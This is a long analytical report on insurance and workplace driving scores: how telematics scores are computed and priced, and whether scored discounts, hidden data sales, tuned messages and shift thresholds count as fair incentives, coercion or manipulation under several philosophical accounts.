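# When scoring people to change their behaviour is a legitimate incentive and when it is manipulation

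## How a driving score is made and fed back to the driver

A driving score is a number, often from 0 to 100, that software computes from sensor data to rate how safely someone drives. Collecting this data is called telematics: a phone, a plug-in device or the car's own sensors measure the driving and send the data on. Insurers use it to sell usage-based insurance, which is car insurance whose price depends on measured driving. An insurer cannot otherwise see how its customers drive, and people may take less care when someone else pays for the harm, a problem economists call moral hazard. A score shows the insurer how they drive. When drivers can also see the score and money depends on it, it becomes a way to change how they drive, and people disagree about whether that is a fair incentive or manipulation.

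Lenders score borrowers, haulage firms score their drivers, and delivery and ride-hailing apps score the people who work through them. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) also gives the examples of warehouse workers and health insurers' customers.

Car insurance is the largest case with good measurements. According to JD Power's *Digital Becomes the New Front Door for Auto Insurance Shopping* (2026), 20% of US car insurance customers have a usage-based policy, as do 34% of those buying from a new insurer. The survey covered only people who had recently asked a rival insurer for a quote, so 20% is a rough figure for drivers in general. The often-quoted "nearly 1 in 5 US drivers" comes from the firm's 2023 survey, so if the two are comparable, the overall share has barely changed in three years.

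### One trip

Suppose a driver makes a five-mile, fifteen-minute trip to work with a scoring app on her phone. She pulls away briskly from a traffic light and later brakes hard for a pedestrian, both at about a third of the acceleration due to gravity (0.33 g). For twenty seconds she drives 12 mph over the limit. She also types a reply to a message while moving at 5 mph in a queue.

The app records location, speed and movement from the phone's sensors, and must first estimate whether the phone's owner was driving. Way to Drive, a research app that the University of Pennsylvania licenses from Cambridge Mobile Telematics, runs the same algorithms as many insurers' apps. It gives every trip a number from 0 to 100 for how likely the owner was to have been driving. *Handheld Cellphone Use and Risky Driving in Adolescents* (McDonald, Rix and colleagues, 2024) reports that this classification was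 97% accurate in a validation study with adults. Users can correct the errors. The data firm LexisNexis Risk Solutions is bringing a system to insurers' apps that computes the driving score on the phone itself, but Carscoops' *Your Insurer’s App May Soon Judge Your Driving From Your Phone* notes that the firm has not specified how it identifies a passenger.

The app then identifies events, and most apps use simple rules for this. By default, Way to Drive counts braking at 0.30 g or more and acceleration at 0.27 g or more, so both of our driver's manoeuvres count. Progressive, a large US insurer, uses higher thresholds. Its *Snapshot Program Details* defines a hard brake as a loss of about 7 mph per second (roughly 0.32 g) and a fast start as a gain of about 9 mph per second (roughly 0.41 g), so her braking would only just count and her start would not. When McDonald and colleagues studied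 teenagers with Way to Drive, they set the thresholds at 0.40 g for braking and 0.35 g for acceleration, and neither manoeuvre would have counted.

Some companies have stopped using fixed thresholds. *Incentive-Based Telematics and Driver Safety* (Kontaxi, Sideris and colleagues, 2025) describes a Greek app whose maker, OSeven, uses machine learning to recognise harsh braking and acceleration from patterns across several sensors. This may well detect harsh driving more accurately, but OSeven keeps the details secret, so a driver can't work out beforehand whether a given stop will count as harsh.

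Driving scores measure speeding by comparing GPS speed with the limit on a digital map. Way to Drive counts speeding only at 10 mph or more over the limit, so the twenty seconds count. For phone use, McDonald and colleagues added up the seconds of typing, swiping and handheld calls above 8 mph, so the reply typed in the queue doesn't count.

None of these rules accounts for the pedestrian. *Real-Time Driver Safety Scoring Through Inverse Crash Probability Modeling* (2026) criticises event-based scoring in general on the same grounds, because a driver loses points for a hard brake whether or not someone was crossing the road. The usual defence is that people who look ahead and keep their distance need fewer emergency stops, so the rate over many trips is informative even when a single event is not. A driver needs some trust to accept this in the moment.

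### From events to a number

Ebert, McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving*, imitated a typical insurance programme with 1,449 US drivers. Each of four behaviours (phone use, speeding, braking and acceleration) got its own score from 0 to 100. Cambridge Mobile Telematics does not disclose its formula, but the researchers told drivers roughly what a score of 90 required, such as fewer than three hard brakes per 100 miles and less than 15 seconds of speeding per hour. Our driver's one hard brake in five miles is a rate of 20 per 100 miles, and her twenty seconds of speeding come to 80 seconds per hour, so a single trip can look bad. Averaging reduces the effect of one bad trip. Longer trips counted more in each weekly score, the final score for a behaviour was the mean of the baseline and twelve weekly scores,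 and the overall safety score was the unweighted mean of the four behaviour scores.

Not all programmes weight the parts of a score equally. *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (Cevolini, Morotti and colleagues, 2024) examines an app in which the insurer sets the weights. One of its four sub-scores, called "contextual", falls with time spent driving at night, in rush hour or on urban roads. A nurse who works late shifts in a city would lose points on this sub-score however gently she drove.

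The carmaker Tesla, which also sells insurance, publishes its whole recipe. Tesla's *Safety Score* first predicts P, the number of collisions per million miles, by multiplying a base rate by one factor for each kind of behaviour. In rounded form:

P = 0.328 × 1.259^(hard braking) × 1.008^(aggressive turning) × 1.002^(unsafe following) × 1.181^(forced shut-off of driver assistance) × 1.030^(late-night driving) × 1.040^(excessive speeding) × 1.011^(unbuckled driving)

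Score = 118.83 − 57.44 × P

With every measure at zero, P is 0.328 and the score is exactly 100. Raising only the hard-braking measure to 1 increases P by 26%, to 0.413, and lowers the score to about 95. Raising it to 2 lowers the score to about 89. The second step lowers the score more than the first because the factors multiply. Tesla fitted the weights to more than 26.5 billion miles of driving, but any owner can use them to repeat the score calculation.

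Even with a published formula, the score is neither stable nor neutral. A forced shut-off of driver assistance now raises predicted collisions by 18%, compared with 32% in an earlier formula listed in Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*. A driver's score may therefore change when Tesla refits the model, even if their driving stays the same. The score on the app's main screen also includes miles driven by FSD (Supervised), the driver-assistance system that Tesla sells, and counts each of them as 100. Someone who scores 80 by hand and lets the system drive half the miles sees a 90.

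### From the number to a price

Drivers see their scores sooner than any change in price. The app that Cevolini and colleagues studied shows the score straight after each trip, with the critical events marked on a map. In the trial by Ebert and colleagues, drivers got their scores by text every Sunday and a safety tip every Monday. Progressive's Snapshot programme changes the price only at renewal, every six or twelve months, and can raise or lower it. The Snapshot result also depends on things other than driving skill, including minutes spent driving, weekend trips between midnight and 4 a.m., and how regular the trips are.

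Insurers often use another model to turn the score into a premium, and that model is harder to explain than the score. Increasingly, it uses machine learning on many variables. Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, studied what an insurer could truthfully tell a customer who wants to pay less. Using 98,058 synthetic telematics policies, they applied four techniques that search for a change, within the customer's control, that would lower the model's prediction. They then checked whether the recommended changes would still bring an improvement after accounting for the model's uncertainty. At 80% confidence, between 0.2% and 3.8% of them did. The data are artificial, and real portfolios may behave better. Still, a promise that gentler braking will lower the premium is much shakier than a promise that it will raise the score.

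So learned models are used mostly at the start and end of the process, to guess who drove and to set the price. Much of the work in between is counting and averaging, with weights that somebody chose or fitted.

### Watched, told, paid, penalised

A programme like Snapshot watches a driver, tells her how she did, pays her for driving well and charges her for driving badly, all at the same time. Any of these might change how she drives, and separating their effects takes some care.

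In the study by Ebert and colleagues, an app monitored one group of 372 drivers for twelve weeks without giving them scores or a bonus for safe driving, while the other three groups received scores and could earn up to $100. The comparison shows what scores and payment together add to monitoring, but not which of the two made the difference, because every group that got scores was also offered money. Customers of the insurance policy studied by Cevolini and colleagues received scores but no reward. Kontaxi and colleagues tested scores and payment in sequence, with three months of feedback followed by short challenges that paid vouchers worth €2 or €5. However, the same 86 drivers went through both phases, so the effect of a change in weather or traffic could be mistaken for an effect of the vouchers.

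Trials tend to leave out penalties. In the Pennsylvania trial, the worst a driver could do was earn a smaller bonus. A Snapshot customer can end up paying more than before, and one who quits after 45 days but before Progressive has enough data gets a surcharge at renewal.

### Persuasion, incentives, coercion and manipulation

These parts also influence the driver in different ways. Rational persuasion means giving someone reasons and accurate information and leaving her to weigh them. A good example is the Monday tip in the trial that explained that leaving three minutes earlier for a 20-mile trip saves you from having to drive 10 mph over the limit. An incentive is a reward or penalty attached to an act to make it more or less likely, such as the $100. Coercion is getting someone to act by a threat that leaves no reasonable alternative.

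Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* reports that it is commonly described as influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and gives examples such as guilt trips, flattering charm and playing on someone's fears. This description is too broad to be a full definition, because it also covers ordinary discounts, which hardly anyone considers manipulative.

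The encyclopedia therefore separates two questions. The identification question is which influences are manipulative and what they have in common; proposed answers include hiddenness, trickery and pressure. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong, and what makes it wrong when it is. The answers constrain each other. Someone who counts everything except persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong, has to condemn every discount for careful driving, and most people would give up one of those two claims before doing that.

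Because bad driving endangers other people, it is particularly important here to separate whether a message is manipulative from whether it is justified. A frightening message about crashes might be manipulative but justified by the lives it saves, or it might not be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulation if what she plans to do is seriously immoral, which texting at 70 mph may be.

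### Four example programmes

This report applies the competing views to four simplified programmes. The *open-discount programme* is the baseline. A driver enrols, sees the rules and the score, and pays less for the next policy if the score is high. Consumer Reports describes a substitute teacher near Milwaukee in roughly this position. She let the insurer State Farm record her speed, braking, phone use and location, and was soon paying about $20 less a month. She said, "I still think it's an invasion," but she kept the discount.

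In a *hidden-sale programme*, a carmaker scores the driver and sells the data to insurers without clearly telling the driver. KIRO 7's *Is your car sharing your data with insurers?* (2026), republished from the comparison site The Zebra, reports that many vehicles share driving data with insurers, often without the driver's consent, and that lawsuits have followed.

In the *tuned-message programme* the driver enrols openly, as in the baseline, but a learning system picks the wording, timing, streaks and loss warnings that most change what she does. The trial by Ebert and colleagues used an earlier, milder form of this. Drivers with weekly goals saw a cartoon car that gained or lost luxuries, with messages such as "Oh no! You lost the high-end sound system upgrade." A fixed rule chose the messages and was the same for everyone in the group, whereas a learning system would try many messages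 on each driver and keep the ones that worked on her.

In the *work-score programme*, a delivery driver loses shifts when the score falls below a threshold. Cristianini and Scantamburlo quote the publisher Tim O'Reilly, who in 2013 praised ride-hailing ratings because "drivers who provide poor service are eliminated". Whether the threat of losing shifts amounts to coercion depends largely on what other work the driver could get.

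## The view that a disclosed score is a fair exchange

Economists and insurers defend the open-discount programme as a trade. Careful driving is worth money to the insurer, and a score lets the insurer reward the driver for it with a discount. Loretta Worters, an insurance industry spokesperson, says in Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Give Up Your Privacy to Save on Auto Insurance* that the programmes "give drivers a financial incentive to drive less" and, depending on what the insurer monitors, to drive more carefully.

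### What is wrong with a flat premium

Suppose an insurer charges every driver $1,000 a year. Half the drivers are careful and have expected claims of $900 each, while the careless half have expected claims of $1,100 each. The careful drivers then each pay $100 more than their expected claims, and that money covers the shortfall from the careless drivers.

Real tariffs are not that flat, since insurers have long sorted customers by age, sex and past claims. But age and sex are only proxies for how someone drives. Cevolini and colleagues point out that they correlate with crashes without causing them, whereas using a phone at the wheel does cause crashes. Some scholars therefore think it fairer to base premiums on conduct. When premiums depend on age, a cautious twenty-year-old pays for how other twenty-year-olds drive, and her age, unlike her phone use, is something she can't change.

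A flat premium also gives customers no reason to take care, so it does nothing to reduce moral hazard. A deductible is one remedy, because it makes the customer pay part of any loss. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, showed that the best accident policies include a deductible when moral hazard is present. But a deductible penalises bad luck as well as carelessness, and it leaves customers with some of the risk they bought insurance to avoid.

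Monitoring the conduct itself is a more direct remedy. Holmstrom proved that any additional information about the customer's action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off, so a driving score can be useful without measuring care perfectly. But his model assumes that customers value only money and effort, so the proof doesn't cover people who dislike being watched in itself.

Weisburd's *Identifying moral hazard in car insurance contracts* estimated how insurance cover affects drivers' accident rates. It used the fact that many Israeli employers provide car insurance as a benefit, so the employer, not the driver, decides how generous the cover is. Every $100 off the driver's cost of an accident raised the probability of having one by 1.7 percentage points, about a tenth of the average rate of 16.3%.

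Jin (2023), in *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention*, used phone sensor data from drivers at a ride company and got a different answer. When changes in state rules reduced the drivers' insurance cover, their handheld phone use did not detectably change. They also used their phones almost as much in the rain, when doing so is much more dangerous. Jin suspects that studies based on claims partly measure how often people report accidents, since drivers with better cover have more reason to claim. That is a fair worry about the Israeli result, but Jin looked at only one habit, and drivers may respond more in how fast or how often they drive. A score might also work where a deductible fails, because it turns a remote cost into one the driver sees every week.

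### The $150 discount

Take one driver who pays the $1,000. Driving carefully would cut her expected crash costs by $200 a year, but it would take time and effort that she values at $120, for instance in leaving earlier and hanging back from the car in front. The insurer pays for the crashes, so it would keep the $200 and she would be out $120. She doesn't bother, and a possible gain of $80 is lost.

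An insurer offers $150 off to customers whose scores show careful driving. A customer who puts in effort she values at $120 to get the discount is $30 better off. The insurer gives up $150 and saves $200, so it is $50 better off, and neither of them had to be generous.

Any discount between $120 and $200 would leave both the driver and the insurer better off. If careful driving cost her $250, no discount could, and an economist would say that the insurer should then leave her alone, at least if nobody else is affected. *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection* (Reimers and Shiller, 2018) has the same threshold in its model of scored insurance, where permanent monitoring is worthwhile only if the effort costs less than the accidents it prevents.

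Ben-Shahar and Logue, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argue that insurance pricing has an advantage over regulation. A law imposes the same precaution on everyone, but when an insurer prices the risk, people who find the precaution easy take it and others don't. The two compare such premiums to a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their activity does to others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies this line of thought to AI companies, lists car telematics and inspections of nuclear plants among insurers' tools.

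Other people on the road gain too, and the $200 leaves out some of their gain. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic (2006), in *The Accident Externality from Driving*, estimated that one more typical driver in California adds $1,725 to $3,239 a year to other drivers' insurance costs. That is the effect of an additional car, whoever drives it, but it shows how much of the cost of driving falls on other people. Edlin's earlier *Per-Mile Premiums for Auto Insurance* estimated that charging by the mile would save $9.8 to $12.7 billion nationally in insured accident costs, after subtracting the value of the trips people gave up.

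Suppose our driver's care also saves strangers $100 that her insurer would never have paid. The total gain is then $180, not $80. Her careful driving would be worthwhile overall even if the effort cost her $250, but no insurer would pay her enough to do it. Reimers and Shiller conclude that insurers may monitor drivers too little, contrary to what the public tends to think.

### Why an offer is not manipulation

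This shows that the trade can be useful, but manipulation can be useful too. Defenders can explain why a discount isn't manipulation by using a contrast drawn by the philosopher Joseph Raz, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Raz holds that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves the options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preference, or adopts goals".

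An open discount neither takes away a driver's options nor manipulates her. If she could buy a policy for $1,000 before the offer, she still can, and she can now pay $850 instead if she drives carefully and lets the insurer monitor her. The $150 saving is a real reason to accept, like a price cut in a shop. The offer doesn't depend on guilt, a false belief or a lapse of attention, and it works at least as well on a driver who knows exactly what the insurer is doing.

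According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Claudia Mills draws a similar line. One person can influence another by changing external features of her choice, for example by offering a discount, or by working on something internal to her. Mills calls only some cases of the internal kind "manipulation".

But this can't be the whole defence, because some changes to a person's situation do look manipulative. In the encyclopedia's example, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fools a police officer into thinking he is suicidal. The psychiatrist sees through him, but hospital rules force her to admit him anyway. He still seems to have manipulated her, even though he changed her situation and not her beliefs. A friend who threatens to end the friendship unless he gets his way is a similar case.

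I think a defender should say that the difference is whether the old options remain. The patient took away the psychiatrist's option of sending him home, and the friend takes away the option of saying no and staying friends. The insurer takes away nothing, as long as drivers who refuse can still buy the $1,000 policy. The political theorist Ruth Grant, who wrote a book on incentives, would object that even an offer like this is a form of power.

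### What has to be true

So the defence holds only for programmes where the score tracks risk, the driver understands the deal, refusing leaves her no worse off, and the insurer shares the gain.

Scores do contain information about risk. According to Progressive figures that Reimers and Shiller cite, a driver who brakes hard more than eight times in 500 miles is 73% more likely to have an accident. But a score can predict crashes well without rewarding care. Suppose the habits that raise our driver's score cut crash costs by only $100. She still gains $30 from her $150 discount after subtracting $120 for her effort, but the insurer loses $50, and the effort costs more than it saves.

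Ben-Shahar and Logue would reply that an insurer, unlike a government agency, pays for its own pricing mistakes, so this one shouldn't last. That is a good reply when the score predicts badly, but it is weaker when the score predicts well for reasons the driver can't change, like a city nurse's night shifts, because the insurer profits from sorting its customers even if nobody drives better. In Reimers and Shiller's model, when careful driving costs more than it saves, insurers monitor briefly to find the good drivers and then stop. In its early programmes, Progressive monitored some customers for as little as 30 days and gave them permanent discounts.

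Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy* found that most insurers share few details about what they collect and measure. A driver who doesn't know that late trips count against her can't decide whether to give them up. Pricing may also become harder to explain. *Prescriptive Optimization for Adaptive Auto-insurance Pricing with Telematics Data* (He and Mintz, 2026) models how drivers respond to discounts over time, then divides a limited discount budget among customers. On a simulated portfolio, this reduced both claims and losses compared with fixed schemes, which is the mutual gain that defenders promise. But an insurer that spends its budget where it changes the most behaviour could well give different discounts to two equally careful drivers, and it would struggle to explain that rule simply to customers.

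Drivers can also know a fact without having it in mind. Jin's company sent one text message to a random subset of drivers who used their phones a lot, drawing attention to the habit and mentioning that complaints about unsafe driving could lead to suspension. Phone use fell by a third on the first day and was still 15% lower after a month. It also fell on the way to pick up passengers, when nobody was in the car to complain. So the problem was probably in large part inattention, and a plain reminder can help someone act on reasons she already has.

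**Refusing.** Most large US insurers keep scoring optional, but Consumers' Checkbook names Metromile and Root as companies that require it of every customer. That matters little while rivals sell ordinary policies at the old price. It matters a lot if the old price goes up. Here is the same driver under four price lists:

| Price list | Premium without a score | Premium if scored and careful | Driver's gain over the flat premium | Insurer's gain |
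|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat premium | $1,000 | none | $0 | $0 |
| $150 discount | $1,000 | $850 | $30 | $50 |
| $125 discount | $1,000 | $875 | $5 | $75 |
| $50 discount, $100 surcharge for refusing | $1,100 | $950 | −$70 | $150 |

The second and fourth price lists have the same $150 gap between the scored and unscored premiums, so our driver has the same reason to enrol and will enrol under both. Under the fourth, she ends up $70 worse off than before the programme existed. Her enrolment shows only that she preferred the scored premium to the unscored one when she signed up.

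The surcharge can arise without anyone intending it. If the careful half of the customers move to scored policies, the ones left behind cost $1,100 each, and the ordinary premium has to rise to match. Reimers and Shiller note that their model produces this result. A careless driver who refuses scoring loses a subsidy, which won't trouble defenders of scoring. But a careful driver who refuses because she doesn't want a company tracking her movements now pays $200 more than she costs. Drivers like her are common enough to matter. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021) reports an estimate that drivers would on average give up $93 to avoid monitoring, though some of that may be to avoid the effort of driving well.

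An insurer with no rivals could keep more of the gain by offering a discount of $121 instead of the $150 in the example. Reimers and Shiller found signs of this in a 2014 filing by Progressive. The safest-scoring customers got the biggest discounts but were also the most profitable, with claims at 30.7% of their premiums, against an industry average of 63.6%.

Competition should push discounts up. Reimers and Shiller found that the first insurer to offer scoring in a state made extra profits, which shrank once four or five firms were in the market. But scoring could also weaken competition. *Effects of Monitoring Technology on the Insurance Market* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) models two insurers, one of which adopts monitoring. The two then target different kinds of driver and compete less, which leaves drivers with less. The rival may not want the technology even if it is free. Reimers and Shiller's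 evidence comes from actual markets, but a market with only a couple of sellers could look more like Chen and Jiang's model.

A stingy discount is a different kind of failing from the others. A driver who understands the terms and accepts $125 has been neither tricked nor forced, and can complain at most that the split is unequal.

### The four programmes

The *open-discount programme* is a fair incentive when all four conditions hold. If the score does not track risk, the programme is a bad bargain, but it is dishonest only if the insurer knows this and keeps telling customers that the score rewards safety. If refusing brings a surcharge, the programme starts to look like pressure, and how serious that is depends on whether the customer can buy an ordinary policy from another insurer.

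The *hidden-sale programme* fails on both understanding and refusal, and the argument from exchange doesn't support it because the driver is never made an offer. She also can't change how she drives in response to a price she doesn't know about, so the $200 saving never happens. An economist could still say that the data let careful drivers stop paying for careless ones, but that is an argument for accurate prices and doesn't show that anyone agreed to anything. Raz's contrast doesn't clearly make the programme manipulation, because secret scoring leaves her decisions about driving unchanged, and the programme is closer to taking her data without asking.

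For the *tuned-message programme*, the argument covers only the discount. Suppose the insurer cuts the discount to $100, and the streaks and loss warnings keep our driver just as careful as before. She now spends $120 to get $100, a deal she would have turned down if someone had put it to her plainly, and the insurer's gain has risen from $50 to $100. The messages produce some of the care that the discount used to produce. We can't tell from the discount whether they are harmless reminders like the one Jin tested or have got her to overrate what she stands to lose, which is much nearer to what Raz had in mind.

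In the *work-score programme*, refusing the score usually means refusing the job. If the driver could easily find similar work without a score, a defender can treat the threshold as another term of the contract, like a requirement to wear a uniform. If she couldn't, the condition about refusal fails, and under Raz's distinction the charge is coercion rather than manipulation, since the threat works by closing off her options. A score that tracks risk badly leaves her worse off still, because she can lose shifts for hard braking that kept her from hitting someone.

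## The views that manipulation is hidden, misleading or careless influence

A discount can be fair while the messages that come with it are manipulative. Judging the messages depends on what makes an influence manipulative, and philosophers disagree about that. Some think that manipulators hide what they are doing, others that they lead people into mistakes, and others that they don't care whether people see any reason to do what they are steered towards. Still others treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, which is close to the view that incentives are a form of power.

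### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers a person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting her choice.

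If manipulation is hidden influence, it is easy to distinguish from persuasion and threats, which are usually open. We find out about manipulation only afterwards, if at all, and then feel that someone has played us. A manipulator can hide an influence by lying, but may not need to say anything false.

Suppose a psychiatrist pays to show her contact details to visitors of a health website. Susser and colleagues see nothing wrong with that. Now suppose she shows the same advertisement only to people whose data suggest depression, at the hours when they probably feel worst. The wording may be accurate, but the people who see it don't know why it appeared at that moment.

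Scoring software can use the same means. A phone records its owner's behaviour, an app can change what it shows her from day to day, and people stop noticing an app once they are used to it.

Secrecy alone doesn't make the hidden-sale programme manipulative. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, points out that a nurse who assists at your operation may influence you without your noticing, and that this isn't manipulation. A carmaker that secretly scores a driver influences her decision to switch on the car's connected services, though not how she drives. Suppose the sign-up screen offers trip summaries and safety tips, and mentions the sale of data only in a document that hardly anyone opens. The carmaker is relying on people's well-known failure to read terms to keep from her the fact most likely to change her mind. So it has manipulated her into signing up, and what it does with the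 data afterwards is a separate wrong.

In the tuned-message programme, the driver sees every message but not how the system chose it. If the system has learned that she gives in to loss warnings on Sunday evenings, it sends her one then because of a fact about her that she may not know. That makes the influence hidden, and a line in the terms about "personalised messages" would hardly change this. Susser and colleagues argue that telling people they are targets doesn't neutralise manipulation, because they also need to know who is targeting them and with which strategies.

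Susser and colleagues are more lenient about tricks that people can see through. When Uber drivers tried to leave the app, it reminded them how close they were to an earnings goal. Lyft set its drivers game-like challenges and gave badges for completing them. Susser and colleagues say that not all such practices are manipulative, since many drivers probably understand what is going on. They would presumably say the same about a streak counter in an insurance app.

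If manipulation is hidden influence, neither the open-discount programme nor the work-score programme is manipulative, because nothing about either is hidden. A delivery driver who knows she will lose shifts if her score falls below 70 may be facing coercion, but nobody is influencing her in secret.

### Manipulation in plain sight

Much of what people call manipulation isn't hidden, which is a problem for this account. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels, though she knows what he is doing. In another example, from the philosopher Moti Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other keeps drinking in front of her and offering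 her drinks, and makes no secret of why. She relapses, her work suffers and she loses the promotion.

Susser and colleagues reply that in most such cases the manipulator tried to conceal the strategy and failed. Once someone knows that another person is trying to influence her, she can take that into account like any other fact, so strictly speaking the manipulator has only attempted manipulation.

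Klenk thinks this wrongly puts the burden on victims rather than manipulators. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride ("imagine what your colleagues would think"), and the buyer notices. If manipulation has to stay hidden, the salesman hasn't manipulated him, but only because the buyer was alert or lucky. It also seems to follow that victims should have been more alert, and that governments should educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

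The distinction between attempt and success answers part of this, since we can blame the salesman for trying. But it doesn't help with the case of Janice, whose father never tried to hide anything, or with Klenk's example of an online marketer who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She is an expert in targeting and knows exactly why they appear, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

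A driver in the tuned-message programme could be in the same position. Even if the insurer published its whole procedure and told her which weakness each message exploits, the messages might still work. The hidden-influence account would then imply that she was no longer being manipulated, which is hard to believe.

### Misleading influence

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, proposes that to manipulate someone is to try to lead her astray. He imagines that people have "psychological levers" for belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting, and that a manipulator tries to move a lever away from that setting. Beliefs should be true, and we should attend to the ones relevant to our situation. Desires should match what we believe we have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts, and should make things stand out only as much as they matter.

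Shakespeare's Iago is the standard example of manipulation as misleading influence. He convinces Othello that Desdemona is unfaithful largely by hinting, and by letting things like a misplaced handkerchief look like evidence. This view explains how someone can manipulate with true statements, by drawing attention to facts that don't matter. It can also explain manipulation that isn't hidden. A man who sulks because it isn't his turn to choose the restaurant wants his friend to give his wishes more weight than they deserve, and this is manipulative even if she knows he is sulking.

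The method alone doesn't determine whether an influence is manipulative. According to Noggle, you don't manipulate someone if you describe starving children vividly so that he gives their suffering the weight you think it deserves. The same description would be manipulative if you used it to distract him from something more important.

For Noggle, the ideal setting is whatever the influencer believes it is. Lying works the same way, since someone who says what he honestly believes isn't lying even if he is wrong. Noggle also wants people to be able to tell whether they are manipulating. But his view implies that sincere people can't manipulate. In Barnhill's example, Janice's father really thinks that she ought to feel extremely guilty, so Noggle would have to say that the father didn't manipulate her. Other philosophers use an objective standard, on which he did manipulate her if the guilt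 was out of proportion.

Barnhill's own definition adds that the faulty belief, desire or emotion is typically against the person's interests, or probably so in the particular case. This matters for safety messages, because the driver who stays careful for a $100 discount under the influence of streaks and warnings loses $20 on the deal but is also less likely to end up in hospital.

### A warning, a streak and a statistic

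Suppose the driver with the $150 discount has had a bad week that will cut the discount by $6. If the insurer tells her, "This week cost you $6," it is giving her relevant information, but if it tells her, "You are about to lose your discount," it is trying to give her a false belief. It could also send a red alert with "$150" in huge type and the $6 underneath. Every word might be accurate, but on Noggle's account this is manipulation too, because the insurer means the layout to make her worry about losing money that isn't at risk.

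The choice between "You lost $6" and "You have kept $144" is harder to judge. People react differently to equivalent descriptions. Some evidence suggests, for instance, that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% death rate. Some defenders of nudges (small changes to how a choice is presented) conclude that, because the insurer has to use some wording, deliberately picking one can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the good answer that you can't avoid bumping into people on a crowded train, but that doesn't entitle you to bump a rival for a job out of the door. Noggle would allow the loss wording if the insurer honestly thinks it gives $6 about the right weight, but not if the insurer chose it because it makes $6 feel like $60.

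A streak counter is usually accurate. Suppose one shows that a driver has gone forty days without touching her phone at the wheel, and that the streak doesn't affect her premium. Picking up the phone today is no more dangerous than it was on the first day, so if she leaves it alone only to save the number, the counter has made something trivial stand out. But she may want to break the habit and be glad of the help. Noggle says that a psychologist who uses conditioning to give a patient desires that match the patient's own beliefs is practising therapy, not manipulation. A phone streak for a driver who wants to leave her phone alone seems much the same.

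What the streak counts therefore matters. A count of days on which she opened the app mainly serves the insurer, while a count of days without a hard brake could be dangerous, because it gives her a reason not to brake hard when a child runs into the road.

According to Progressive, drivers who often brake hard are 73% more likely to have an accident. If, for illustration, other drivers have a 5% chance of an accident in a given year, these drivers have a chance of nearly 9%. An insurer that quotes only the 73%, hoping drivers will mistake it for their chance of crashing, is using a true statement to create a false belief. If it also gives the yearly chances and drivers are still frightened, their fear is a reasonable response to a real danger. The encyclopedia likewise says that graphic portrayals of the dangers of texting while driving aren't obviously manipulative, even when they tell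 people nothing new.

Whether an influence is manipulative can depend on its timing. Noggle describes a man who reminds his anxious partner that she may lose her job while they are arguing about whose family to visit, so that her anxiety will make her give in. An insurer that shows a crash statistic just as the driver is deciding whether to buy breakdown cover does something similar.

The hidden-sale programme also counts as manipulative on this account, since leaving out a relevant fact is a way of misleading someone. Noggle gives the similar example of a charity that doesn't mention how much of each donation goes on its managers' salaries. An honest discount isn't misleading, and neither is an accurate warning that a delivery driver will lose her shifts if her score is low. For the tuned-message programme, we would have to check each message.

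### Pressure and good reasons

This account has trouble with people who apply pressure without misleading anyone. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a terrible cook who tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats what he has made. She may be right to believe him and to be alarmed.

Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, has since revised his theory, which he calls the Mistake Account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now says that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake, and that acting against your own better judgement counts as one. Pressure is manipulative when it works in this way. A tired Uber driver makes that kind of mistake if she knows she should go home but keeps going because the app shows that she is nearly at her goal. A delivery driver who slows down to keep her shifts doesn't, if she needs the money, so the work-score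 programme still isn't manipulation.

Pressure probably doesn't always work like this. The wife who eats the dinner may have sensibly judged that eating it was best. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, who debated the theory with Noggle in the Journal of Practical Ethics, doubts that any strict definition of manipulation is possible. He thinks influence is more manipulative the more closely it resembles operating a machine, and that one sign of this resemblance is exploiting someone's vulnerabilities without being transparent. The tuned-message programme would rank fairly high on this scale. But Cohen also thinks manipulation isn't typically bad, so a high ranking wouldn't show that the programme is wrong.

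Gorin raises a different difficulty by arguing that people can manipulate others with good reasons. Klenk builds on this with the example of a politician who doesn't care about the environment but finds out that voters do. She gives them excellent arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. Klenk thinks that she manipulated them, yet it is hard to say what mistake they made, because they responded well to good arguments.

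Noggle could reply that the voters did get something wrong. They were choosing someone to hold office, and presumably believed that she would act on her arguments. Whether that is true matters to their vote, and she let them believe it. Klenk objects that a related suggestion, that the voters broke a rule against acting on insincere influence, explains manipulation in terms of itself. That objection doesn't seem to apply to a false belief about what she will do in office.

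The reply matters for insurers, who often give good advice for selfish reasons. An insurer might send the Pennsylvania trial's tip about leaving three minutes earlier only to reduce its claims. But a driver can use the tip even if the insurer doesn't care about her, and she probably knows that it wants fewer claims. If she has no false belief about the sender that matters to her decision, a selfish motive doesn't seem enough to make good advice manipulative.

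### Careless influence

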